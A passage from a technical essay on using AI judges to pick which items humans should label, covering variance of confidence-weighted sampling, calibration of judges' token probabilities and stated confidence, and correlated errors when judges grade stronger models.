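The added noise grows quickly as the judge's claimed uncertainty approaches zero. In the modified example used earlier, the judge claimed an error rate of 0.001 on the confident items, but the true rate was 0.02. Confidence-guided sampling then has 13.6 times the variance of uniform sampling, with a standard error of about 5 points instead of 1.4, although the judge makes exactly the same errors as the accurately calibrated one. Zrnic and Candès warn of this case, in which a model reports almost no uncertainty about an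 item on which its error is large. Li and colleagues describe sampling by a language model's stated confidence as brittle because the scores are often overconfident.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found a similar effect with a different estimator. They sorted model outputs into bands by an automatic judge's score, had humans label a random sample from each band, and averaged the human labels with each band weighted by its size. The judge's scores affected which items were labeled but did not enter the average. Giving some bands more than their proportional share of labels reduced the error on some data sets. On others it increased the error, because bands with confident scores received few labels even though the human judgments in them varied a good deal. The way an evaluator divides the labels can therefore add error even when the estimator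 does not correct the judge's verdicts.

### Why an accurate judge gains nothing from the proportional rule

Confidence-guided sampling can give no improvement even when the judge's claims are perfectly accurate, because the proportional rule samples too heavily from uncertain items. For 0/1 verdicts, u is an error rate, and the best inclusion probability is proportional to its square root. In the example, the judge is wrong twenty times as often in the uncertain group as in the confident one. The proportional rule makes an uncertain item twenty times as likely to be labeled as a confident one, but the best rule makes it only about 4.5 times as likely (√20).

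Comparing how much an extra label in each group reduces the variance shows how far each rule is from the best one. Under uniform sampling, an extra label in the uncertain group reduces the variance twenty times as much as one in the confident group, so the uncertain group has too few labels. Under the proportional rule, the ratio is reversed, so the uncertain group has too many. Both rules raise the variance above its minimum by the same amount.

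This is true of any calibrated judge that gives 0/1 verdicts, however its confidence is distributed. Suppose π is proportional to uᵃ. The variance ratio is then E[uᵃ] × E[u¹⁻ᵃ]/E[u], and swapping a and 1 − a doesn't change it. Uniform sampling (a = 0) and the proportional rule (a = 1) therefore have the same variance. The variance is lowest at a = 1/2, which is the square-root rule.

The proportional rule probably became the default because it is close to optimal for a different kind of problem. Zrnic and Candès describe two ideal rules. The first makes π proportional to the square root of the expected squared error for each kind of item. The second, which also requires each item's true label, makes π proportional to the absolute error |Y − f|. Based on the second rule, they recommend training a model to predict |Y − f| and sampling in proportion to the prediction.

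This approach is reasonable for numerical outcomes such as income. If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, the average absolute error is about 80% of the root-mean-square error whatever the spread of the curve, and scaling to the budget removes this constant factor. For a verdict that is either right or wrong, the average absolute error is the error rate and the root-mean-square error is its square root, so their ratio changes with the error rate. The root-mean-square error is 0.14 at an error rate of 0.02 and 0.63 at an error rate of 0.40.

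Differences in notation can hide which sampling rule minimizes the variance. Zrnic and Candès define u as the model's estimate of the absolute error and set π proportional to u. Angelopoulos and colleagues define u as the expected squared error and set π proportional to √u. For 0/1 verdicts, both definitions of u give the chance of a wrong verdict. The first rule then samples in proportion to the error rate and the second in proportion to its square root, so only the second minimizes the variance.

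*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* also notes that a linear relationship between uncertainty and inclusion probability can be suboptimal, especially when uncertainty is very small or very large, and proposes learning a flexible curve instead. However, it describes the proportional rule as minimizing the variance when estimating a single average. This is correct only if the uncertainty u is proportional to the root-mean-square error, and the formula it quotes for yes-or-no labels generally is not.

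When the claimed error rates in the two-group example are accurate, the square-root rule has a variance ratio of 0.60, compared with 1.00 for the proportional rule. It sends humans about 264 uncertain items and 236 confident ones, instead of the proportional rule's 417 and 83. The square-root rule also tolerates more overconfidence, becoming worse than uniform sampling only when the confident group's error rate exceeds about 9%. The proportional rule becomes worse as soon as that rate exceeds the claimed 2%. At 10%, the square-root rule's variance ratio is still only 1.04. In the modified example with a claimed error rate of 0.001, its ratio is 1.00, compared with 13.6 for the proportional rule.

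Even an evaluator who knew the true error rates, 0.40 for uncertain items and 0.10 for confident ones, would gain little from an overconfident judge. The best rule would make uncertain items only twice as likely to be labeled as confident ones, and the variance would be 0.90 times that of uniform sampling.

### When the prediction is a probability

Some judges return a probability p that the item passes, and the evaluator can use p itself as the prediction f instead of rounding it to 0 or 1. If the judge is calibrated, the human label is 1 with probability p and the squared error is then (1 − p)². Otherwise the label is 0 and the squared error is p². The average is

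p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The usual measure of uncertainty is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and Li and colleagues sample in proportion to it in one of their survey experiments. With u defined this way, e² is u(1 − u), and e²/u is 1 − u. This falls as u rises, so the two are negatively correlated even though the judge is calibrated. The variance ratio is

(E[u] − E[u]²) / (E[u] − E[u²])

The average of u² is at least as large as the square of the average of u, so the ratio is never below 1. The loss is usually modest and always less than a factor of two. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio is 1.125. In the ten-thousand-item example, where confidence falls into two distant groups, it is 1.36.

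These ratios compare each rule with uniform sampling that uses the same probabilities, so they do not mean that probabilities make worse predictions than verdicts. In the example with a calibrated judge, switching from verdicts to probabilities lowers the standard error under uniform sampling from 1.4 to 1.2 points. Switching from uniform sampling to the proportional rule then reverses most of that improvement.

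For a calibrated probability p, the correct rule makes π proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Angelopoulos and colleagues use this form when their cheap rater gives a probability. In the example, it gives a variance ratio of 0.69. If the judge is again wrong on 10% of the confident group when its confidence implies 2%, the ratio rises to 1.09, compared with 3.05 under the proportional rule.

When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, even the correct rule has a variance ratio of 0.93. So if items don't separate clearly into easy and hard ones for the judge, using confidence to choose which items to label reduces variance by only about 7%, before accounting for any miscalibration.

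### Why published experiments still report gains

Zrnic and Candès report that rules based on π proportional to u needed fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision with the same predictions. They needed about 25% fewer in a survey of political opinion, 20% to 25% fewer in a study of protein structure, and over 60% fewer when estimating how income varies with age in census data. These results are consistent with the analysis above, because the experiments differed in several ways from the pure proportional rule for 0/1 verdicts.

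In the protein study, Zrnic and Candès used an equal mixture of proportional and uniform inclusion probabilities. In the survey, they chose the proportions of the mixture on earlier data to minimize the variance. An evaluator who samples in strict proportion to a judge's uncertainty is therefore not using the rule that produced these savings. Mixing can have almost the same effect as taking a square root. In the ten-thousand-item example, an equal mixture gives inclusion probabilities of 0.129 and 0.030, and the square-root rule gives 0.132 and 0.030. With accurate claims, both have a variance ratio of 0.60.

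The census experiment used almost no uniform sampling, but its outcome was a number, a person's income. Zrnic and Candès trained a second model to predict the size of the first model's error, and the proportional rule is close to the best one for numerical outcomes. Errors in predicted income can also differ greatly in size, which leaves more room for improvement than yes-or-no labels do.

Miscalibration can also help the proportional rule. For 0/1 verdicts, the rule is exactly right if the true error rate is proportional to u². In the ten-thousand-item example, the true error rate would have to be 0.001 in the confident group, instead of the claimed 0.02, and still 0.40 in the uncertain group. The proportional rule can therefore look better with a judge that overstates its chance of error on easy items than with a calibrated judge, so a gain in an experiment is not evidence that the confidence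 scores were accurate.

The training data matters too. In the main survey experiment, Zrnic and Candès trained their model on half of the survey and applied it to the other half, so the training data included many people similar to those whose answers it predicted. An AI judge that grades a new model usually has no comparable set of labeled examples. When they trained the survey model on only ten responses and did not update it, uncertainty-based sampling did worse than uniform sampling, even with equal mixing. The reduction in labels they report for a version that kept learning implies that sampling with the fixed model needed about a sixth more labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

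## How well judges' token probabilities and stated confidence track their errors

The damage from confidence-guided sampling depends mostly on how often a judge is wrong when its confidence is high. Evaluators get a confidence score from the probability of the verdict token, a number the judge states, agreement among repeated judgments, or the judge's internal activations. The same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends always reporting which signal a calibration evaluation tests.

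### The probability of the verdict token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose an evaluator shows a judge two answers, A and B, and asks for the letter of the better one. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, take the model's raw scores for the two letters, l_A and l_B, and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1:

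p(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B))

The judge's confidence is the larger of p(A) and p(B). If the raw score for A is 4 points higher than the score for B, p(A) is about 0.98 and the claimed uncertainty u is about 0.02. Measuring confidence this way requires no extra model calls, but most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities.

A verdict token's probability means little if the judge writes out its reasoning first. Once the judge has written that A is better because B contains an arithmetic error, it will almost certainly choose A, however weak the argument was. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports this problem in judges that fill in a reasoning field and then a verdict field. The verdict token only repeated a decision already made in the reasoning, so its probability did not show whether another verdict had been a close competitor. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with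 the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that written reasoning often concentrates a judge's probability on a single score. Leaving out the reasoning spreads the probability more widely and often improves the judgments.

The text before an answer also affects the answer's token probability when there is no reasoning. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers fixed and measured their token probabilities after different prompts, using five open models and four question-answering data sets. The average probability was 0.15 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that originally produced it. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.57 to 0.76. An evaluator who measures the probability of a finished verdict under a new prompt may therefore get different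 probabilities and a different ranking of items.

### A stated number

The evaluator can also ask the judge to state its confidence. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) begins "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100" and forbids any other output. Another version asks for the probability that answer A is better than answer B. A reply of 20% means that the judge prefers B, with a claimed uncertainty of 0.20.

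Any model can be asked to state its confidence, but the replies cluster at a few round values, probably because round numbers are common in training text. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that most replies were multiples of five between 80 and 100. Multiples of five also dominate in newer models. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the five most likely tokens at the point where two large open models write their confidence, and found that multiples of five held more than 92% of the probability. On a scale from 0 to 20, their share fell to between 67% and 70%.

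Rounding does little harm in the middle of the scale, where a reply of 60 instead of 62 changes u from 0.38 to 0.40. At the top, rounding 97 down to 95 raises u from 0.03 to 0.05, but rounding it up to 100 makes u zero, so the proportional rule would never send the item to a human for labeling.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also describes interpretability research that found specific circuits that inflate stated confidence in wrong answers.

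A further difficulty is that a judge's token probability or stated confidence refers to its own verdict. Kim and Kang gave models ready-made answers and asked only for the probability that each was correct. These probabilities barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and they tended to be higher for wrong answers that the model itself had given.

### Agreement among repeated judgments

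Tian and colleagues also ran each judgment ten times with some randomness in the output, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence, so eight votes out of ten give 0.8. This method costs ten times as much as one judgment, and ten votes allow only a few levels of confidence. A unanimous vote gives u = 0, as does a stated confidence of 100.

Repeated votes measure a judge's consistency, so they can't reveal an error the judge makes every time. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) compared correct answers with confidently wrong ones for which none of the repeated samples gave the right answer. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, vote share was no better than chance at telling them apart, though stated confidence still helped somewhat. These were question-answering tests, but vote share would also miss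 the errors of a judge that misreads a grading rule in the same way every time.

A more elaborate version shows the judge a different person's past gradings before each run and averages the resulting probabilities. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tested this method and plain token probabilities with GPT-4 as the judge. For both methods, higher confidence did not always mean more agreement with humans, so even ranking judgments by confidence was unreliable in places.

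### Readings from internal activations

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge's activations, the numbers its network computes internally, instead of its output. The judge reasons, expresses its uncertainty in words and gives a verdict. A linear formula, called a probe, then converts the activations at the last token into a probability that the verdict is correct. The researchers fit the probe by minimizing the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one).

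A probe takes about a tenth of the computing that repeated judgments take. But the evaluator needs labeled examples to train it and access to the judge's internals, which rules out most commercial models. Radharapu and colleagues drew their training examples from a collection of about 23,000 response pairs.

### Expected calibration error and the confident end

Researchers most often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort verdicts into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

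ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here n_k is the number of verdicts in bin k and n is the total. In the ten-thousand-item example, the overconfident judge is 0.60 confident on 2,000 items and right on 60% of them, so the gap is zero. On the other 8,000 it is 0.98 confident and right on 90%, so the gap is 0.08. Those 8,000 are 80% of the items, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064.

The table compares this judge with three others. The variance ratios are for sampling in proportion to claimed uncertainty.

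| Claimed error rates (uncertain group, confident group) | Actual error rates | ECE | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.02 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.20, 0.01 | 0.40, 0.02 | 0.048 | 1.00 |
| 0.40, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.064 | 2.52 |
| 0.40, 0.001 | 0.40, 0.02 | 0.015 | 13.6 |

The judge in the last row has a very low ECE but is by far the worst for choosing which items to label. ECE measures differences between stated and actual error rates, while the sampling weights depend on their ratios. If the stated error rate is 0.001 and the actual rate is 0.02, the actual rate is only 1.9 percentage points higher but twenty times as large. The judge in the second row has three times the ECE but does no harm, because it understates all its error rates by the same factor.

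Ten equal-width bins also hide differences among verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Suppose half the verdicts in that bin have 99% confidence and are wrong 4% of the time, and the other half have 91% confidence and are wrong 6% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the gap is zero. Sampling these verdicts in proportion to claimed uncertainty would still give 2.3 times the variance of uniform sampling.

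Tian and colleagues object that ECE overlooks the high-confidence range, which matters most in practice. Their alternative, the TH-Score, combines the accuracy of verdicts in the highest and lowest confidence bands with the share of all verdicts that fall in those bands. It helps in deciding which verdicts to accept without review, but it does not compare predicted and actual error rates within a band, so it cannot show whether the inclusion probabilities are right.

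Radharapu and colleagues prefer the Kuiper statistic. They sort the verdicts by confidence, keep a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence, and report the total's highest value minus its lowest. They also give confident verdicts more weight. The statistic needs no bins, but it too adds up differences instead of ratios.

### Tests of judges

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong answer. The table shows some of their results for stated confidence, in percentage points.

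| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4 | 11.8 | 89.2 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 74.3 | 16.0 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 | 89.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3 | 74.2 | 94.5 |

If a judge is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the sum of its accuracy and ECE, shown in the last column, is its average confidence. That sum is between 82 and 95 for 13 of the 14 models. These judges therefore seem to have stated roughly the same average confidence even though their accuracy ranged from about a fifth to three-quarters, and the differences in ECE mostly reflect differences in accuracy.

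No signal had the lowest ECE for every judge. GPT-4o's ECE was 39 points with stated confidence, 45 with token probabilities and 47 with repeated votes, while Mistral-Nemo's was lowest with token probabilities and highest with stated confidence. Some of the accuracies are far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Something other than wrong choices, such as replies in an unusable format, may have lowered these accuracies and made the overconfidence look worse than it was.

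*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, March 2026) compared token probabilities with stated probabilities on 490 pairs of responses. Landesberg sorted the probabilities that response A was better into five bins and compared each bin's average with how often A won. The average gap was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones.

These averages weight every bin equally. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so an ECE weighted by the number of pairs in each bin would probably be higher than 0.27. The table converts the results for the outer bins into error rates.

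| Signal and preferred answer | Claimed error rate | Actual error rate | Actual ÷ claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, A | 0.02 | 0.39 | 20 |
| Token probability, B | 0.03 | 0.31 | 10 |
| Stated probability, A | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2 |
| Stated probability, B | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.7 |

In the two bins next to the outer bins, the judge's token probabilities implied an error rate of 0.31, but the actual rates were 0.57 and 0.64. The judge was less than twice as likely to be wrong in these two bins as in the outer ones, although its token probabilities implied that it would be more than ten times as likely.

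For a rough calculation, suppose 40% of the pairs are in each outer bin and 10% in each neighboring bin. Compared with uniform sampling, sampling in proportion to claimed uncertainty would then give an estimate with about 2.5 times the variance if the uncertainty comes from token probabilities, and about the same variance if it comes from stated probabilities. These ratios are approximate, partly because bins from only 490 pairs are noisy.

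When a judge scores each response separately, the gap between its scores is another signal of its confidence. In Landesberg's main data set, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. The spread of its scores on a prompt explained 2.5% of the variation in squared error, and Landesberg concludes that the judge's errors were almost unrelated to its confidence. Asking the judge for 95% intervals worked a little better. The intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time, but their width helped identify prompts on which the judge made a bad choice.

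*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) found better results for score gaps. It converts the gap between two responses' scores into a probability, using a formula with one parameter that it fits to human votes for each judge. These probabilities were approximately calibrated for most judges on three collections of human preferences, though two of the seven judges fell short on one collection. The raw gaps therefore contained information about errors, but human labels were needed to turn them into calibrated probabilities.

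### Why an easy benchmark can hide overconfidence

Radharapu and colleagues measured the same judges on a hard benchmark, JudgeBench, and an easy one, RewardBench. For six judges based on Llama and Qwen models, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.107 to 0.263 on JudgeBench and 0.007 to 0.078 on RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate. A fine-tuned Llama judge with 8 billion parameters had the highest ECE on JudgeBench and the lowest on RewardBench. A judge that always states 95% confidence looks well calibrated on any benchmark where it is right 95% of the time. Good calibration on familiar items is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on harder ones, such as answers from a model stronger than the judge.

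The probes, by contrast, underestimated how often the judges were right on RewardBench, so the ECE there was between 0.067 and 0.190. On JudgeBench, they lowered it to between 0.048 and 0.135. Underestimating accuracy is usually the safer mistake when choosing which items humans should label, because a judge that overstates its error rate on easy items sends more of them to humans than necessary, which keeps the weights small.

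The probabilities that very small judges state can be less accurate than a constant guess of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, had eight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters state the probability that an answer was correct, in eight areas including mathematics, coding and summarization. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.41, while answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. Each area had only 40 items, so the results for individual areas are uncertain, but the average is clearly poor.

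### Stronger models and the view from 2023

The idea that stated confidence is fairly well calibrated goes back to a 2023 paper by Katherine Tian and colleagues. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that models' stated scores were better calibrated than their conditional probabilities, but stated scores can still be overconfident. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, from the same year, reported average expected calibration errors (ECEs) above 0.37 for stated confidence in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna.

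Later comparisons differed on whether token probabilities or stated confidence was better. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that stated confidence is usually worse than token probabilities for models trained with reinforcement learning. The comparisons may differ partly because the text before the answer affects the result. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing that text reversed which signal had the lower ECE in 8 of 20 combinations of model and data set.

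Some recent models state their confidence well when they answer questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some about facts that no model could know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Within each generation, larger models scored better than smaller ones, which matters because evaluators often choose small judge models to save money.

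A strong model can be far too confident on very hard tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a frontier model for its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 10%. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71. Neither this result nor ConfidenceBench shows how the same models would perform as judges, because solving a problem differs from judging an answer.

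### When human graders disagree

A judge may also be uncertain about an item because humans disagree about it. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and they call uncertainty from the judge's lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, argues that evaluators should send humans the items where the judge's uncertainty is epistemic, because more labels will not resolve disagreement among experts.

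Lail separates the two by treating the judge's prediction as if it were a certain number of human labels. Suppose a judge predicts that 70% of experts would pass an item, and past labels suggest that its predictions are worth five labels. The prediction then counts as 3.5 passes and 1.5 fails. If one expert passes the item and two fail it, the totals become 4.5 and 3.5, and the estimated pass share falls to 56%. With many labels, the estimate becomes precise even if it settles near an even split, and the uncertainty that remains is human disagreement.

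Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with known biases, using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra in August 2026. The model read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would turn out. His estimate of the model's ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with its actual error. The model's stated confidence did not track its error, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the bias and 15 when it gave enough for almost perfect predictions. This may be partly due to how the model interpreted the question. With no information, equal chances are the best prediction, and the model could have been expressing confidence in that choice.

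The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs that 100 people each labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other. The same model predicted how the labels would divide, and its average error was about three times the difference between two random halves of the annotators. Its stated confidence averaged 90 and was almost unrelated to its errors. Lail then compared rules for choosing a tenth of the items for more labels:

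| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking items by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking them by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from knowing how many labels each item already had. The advantage would largely disappear in the usual form of selective labeling, where every item starts with no labels, because Lail shows that the two rankings nearly agree when all items have equal evidence behind them.

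His aim also differs from that of an evaluator who wants an overall pass rate. Let p be the share of human graders who would pass an item, and let Y be the label from one grader chosen at random. The expected squared error, which determines the best inclusion probability, is then

E[(Y − f)²] = p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The first term comes from human disagreement and the second from the judge's error about the group as a whole. Suppose a judge returns a probability of 0.5. If it correctly predicts that graders are evenly split, the first term is 0.25 and the second is zero. If it is merely uncertain and all graders would pass the item, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. Both items have the same effect on the variance, so both should have the same chance of being sent to a human. Landesberg's formula for the best allocation leads to the same conclusion, since it depends on how much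 the outcome varies, regardless of the cause.

Human labels on contested items are therefore still useful when the goal is an average. In the ten-thousand-item example, 60% of graders might pass each of the 2,000 uncertain items and 40% might fail it, with the judge giving the majority verdict. Its error rate against a single grader would still be 0.40, and the variance ratios would be the same. Disagreement among graders also explains some of the overconfidence found when judges are tested against human labels. If a judge's confidence implies an error rate of 0.02 on such an item, it understates the rate by a factor of twenty, even though no other verdict would match more graders.

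However, asking several people to label the same item is usually a poor use of the budget. If an evaluator collects k labels for each selected item and selects proportionally fewer items, the part of the variance that depends on the labels is proportional to p(1 − p) + k(p − f)², which is smallest when k is 1. As long as similar items remain unlabeled, labeling one of them reduces the variance at least as much as getting a second label for an item that already has one.

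Whether one human label per item is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the target is the share of items that a majority of experts would pass, an item that 55% of experts would pass counts as a pass, but a single expert would fail it 45% of the time. Single labels instead estimate the average share of experts who would pass an item, which can differ from the target. Changing each item's probability of being selected for labeling cannot correct that difference, so the evaluator needs several graders for each contested item that humans label.

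## Confident mistakes when the judged model is stronger than the judge

Evaluators often grade a new model with an older or cheaper judge. As the judged model improves, the judge probably makes a larger share of its errors with high confidence. A stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes tend to look plausible. The judge may be unable to solve the item, and so have no reliable answer to compare against, or it may make the same mistake as the model. Its confidence then measures how convincing the answer looks, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

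Researchers have tested most of these steps by counting the judge's wrong verdicts. Few have also recorded its confidence, so the last step is largely an inference.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then each grade answers from all 15. The graders wrote out their reasoning and gave a verdict without seeing the right answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all graders rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger models in all three subjects.

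The comparison used only problems on which every model gave at least one wrong answer, so harder problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Problem difficulty also had no consistent effect on how often graders rejected wrong answers. But stronger models made different kinds of mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to look for surface errors such as self-contradictions, and found fewer of them in answers from stronger models. In the examples they examined, a strong model would make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

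The stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, but the judge misses a larger share of them, so undeserved passes can become more or less common. For Qwen2.5-72B, that share rises from 32% to 83%, so undeserved passes decline only if the stronger model makes less than about 39% as many mistakes as the weaker one. If the weaker model were wrong on 40% of items and the stronger one on 20%, undeserved passes would rise from 12.8% of all items to 16.6%, while the wrong answers the judge catches would fall from 27.2% to 3.4%. The 40% and 20% are assumed, and the miss rates come from selected problems.

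### Grading questions that the judge cannot answer

A judge that can't solve a problem can still reject an answer that contradicts itself, but it has more trouble with a coherent wrong answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, studied this with 160 questions on business and finance and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered them, and three experts graded each of the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then served as judges, and the researchers compared each judge's grades on questions it had answered correctly with its grades on those it had got wrong.

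The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts when it graded one response at a time. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| What GPT-4o received with the response | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
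| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's grades on questions it had got wrong were barely better than chance, with a margin of error of about 0.14. The other four judges also graded worse on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right, though the difference was small for the weakest judge. Giving the judges an expert's answer restored agreement, which suggests that they could read the responses but lacked the knowledge to grade them.

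A judge weaker than the model it grades can also reject correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found that graders did this more often on harder problems. The graders tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they were grading. On hard problems, the grader's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the wrong rejections. A stronger model probably gives a judge more opportunities for this error, because it is more often right where the judge is wrong. Wrong rejections, like wrong passes, add to the variance of the corrected estimate.

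*Hard2Verify* (2025) is more optimistic, suggesting that a judge may not need to be as strong as the model it grades. Three models solved advanced mathematics problems and then checked the steps of their own solutions, which human annotators also checked. The share of steps that a model graded correctly was consistently higher than the share it had solved correctly. However, a model that approved every step would be right about only the steps it had solved correctly, so the two shares would be equal. A higher share for grading shows some ability to find errors, but not necessarily much.

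### Wrong beliefs that models share

If the judge has its own answer to a question, that answer may be the same wrong one the judged model gave. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, since some wrong options tempt almost anyone, but a judge that falls for the same option as the judged model may still mark the wrong answer correct.

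More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models made by the same company or with the same architecture. They then used some of the models as judges by treating their answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared wrong answers as correct. They underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong. The underrating may be weaker in ordinary use, because a judge that reads the model's reasoning could accept a correct answer that differs from its own.

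In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges grade full answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the solutions. They separately measured how similar each judge was to each model, by how much their multiple-choice answers agreed beyond what their accuracies would produce. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

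### A second judge often makes the same mistake

Evaluators sometimes use several judges and treat their agreement as confidence. This works well only if the judges err independently. Researchers measure dependence by the average correlation ρ between two judges' errors, which is 0 if one judge's errors have no linear relationship to the other's and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. They convert it into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much:

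effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges. However large the panel, the result stays below 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, the data set that Lail used. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 effective votes. They agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on about 29 of them, or 9%. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. An evaluator who used the share of votes as confidence would send none of these errors to a human labeler. Kohli found that item difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

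Other panels gave similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, estimated that 21 judge configurations were worth 2.6 effective votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, counted each verdict as either right or wrong and estimated that a panel of 32 was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes.

Recent, more accurate judges share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The models averaged 92% accuracy and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. At those averages, when one judge is wrong about a pair, each of the others has about a 60% chance of being wrong too. For five small open models, the correlation was 0.20. Adjusting for item difficulty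 hardly changed the result for the frontier models, and the experiment did not identify the cause of the correlation. Mistakes in the reference labels may account for part of it, because when judges err on only 8% of pairs, a few wrong labels that count against all of them can raise the correlation considerably.

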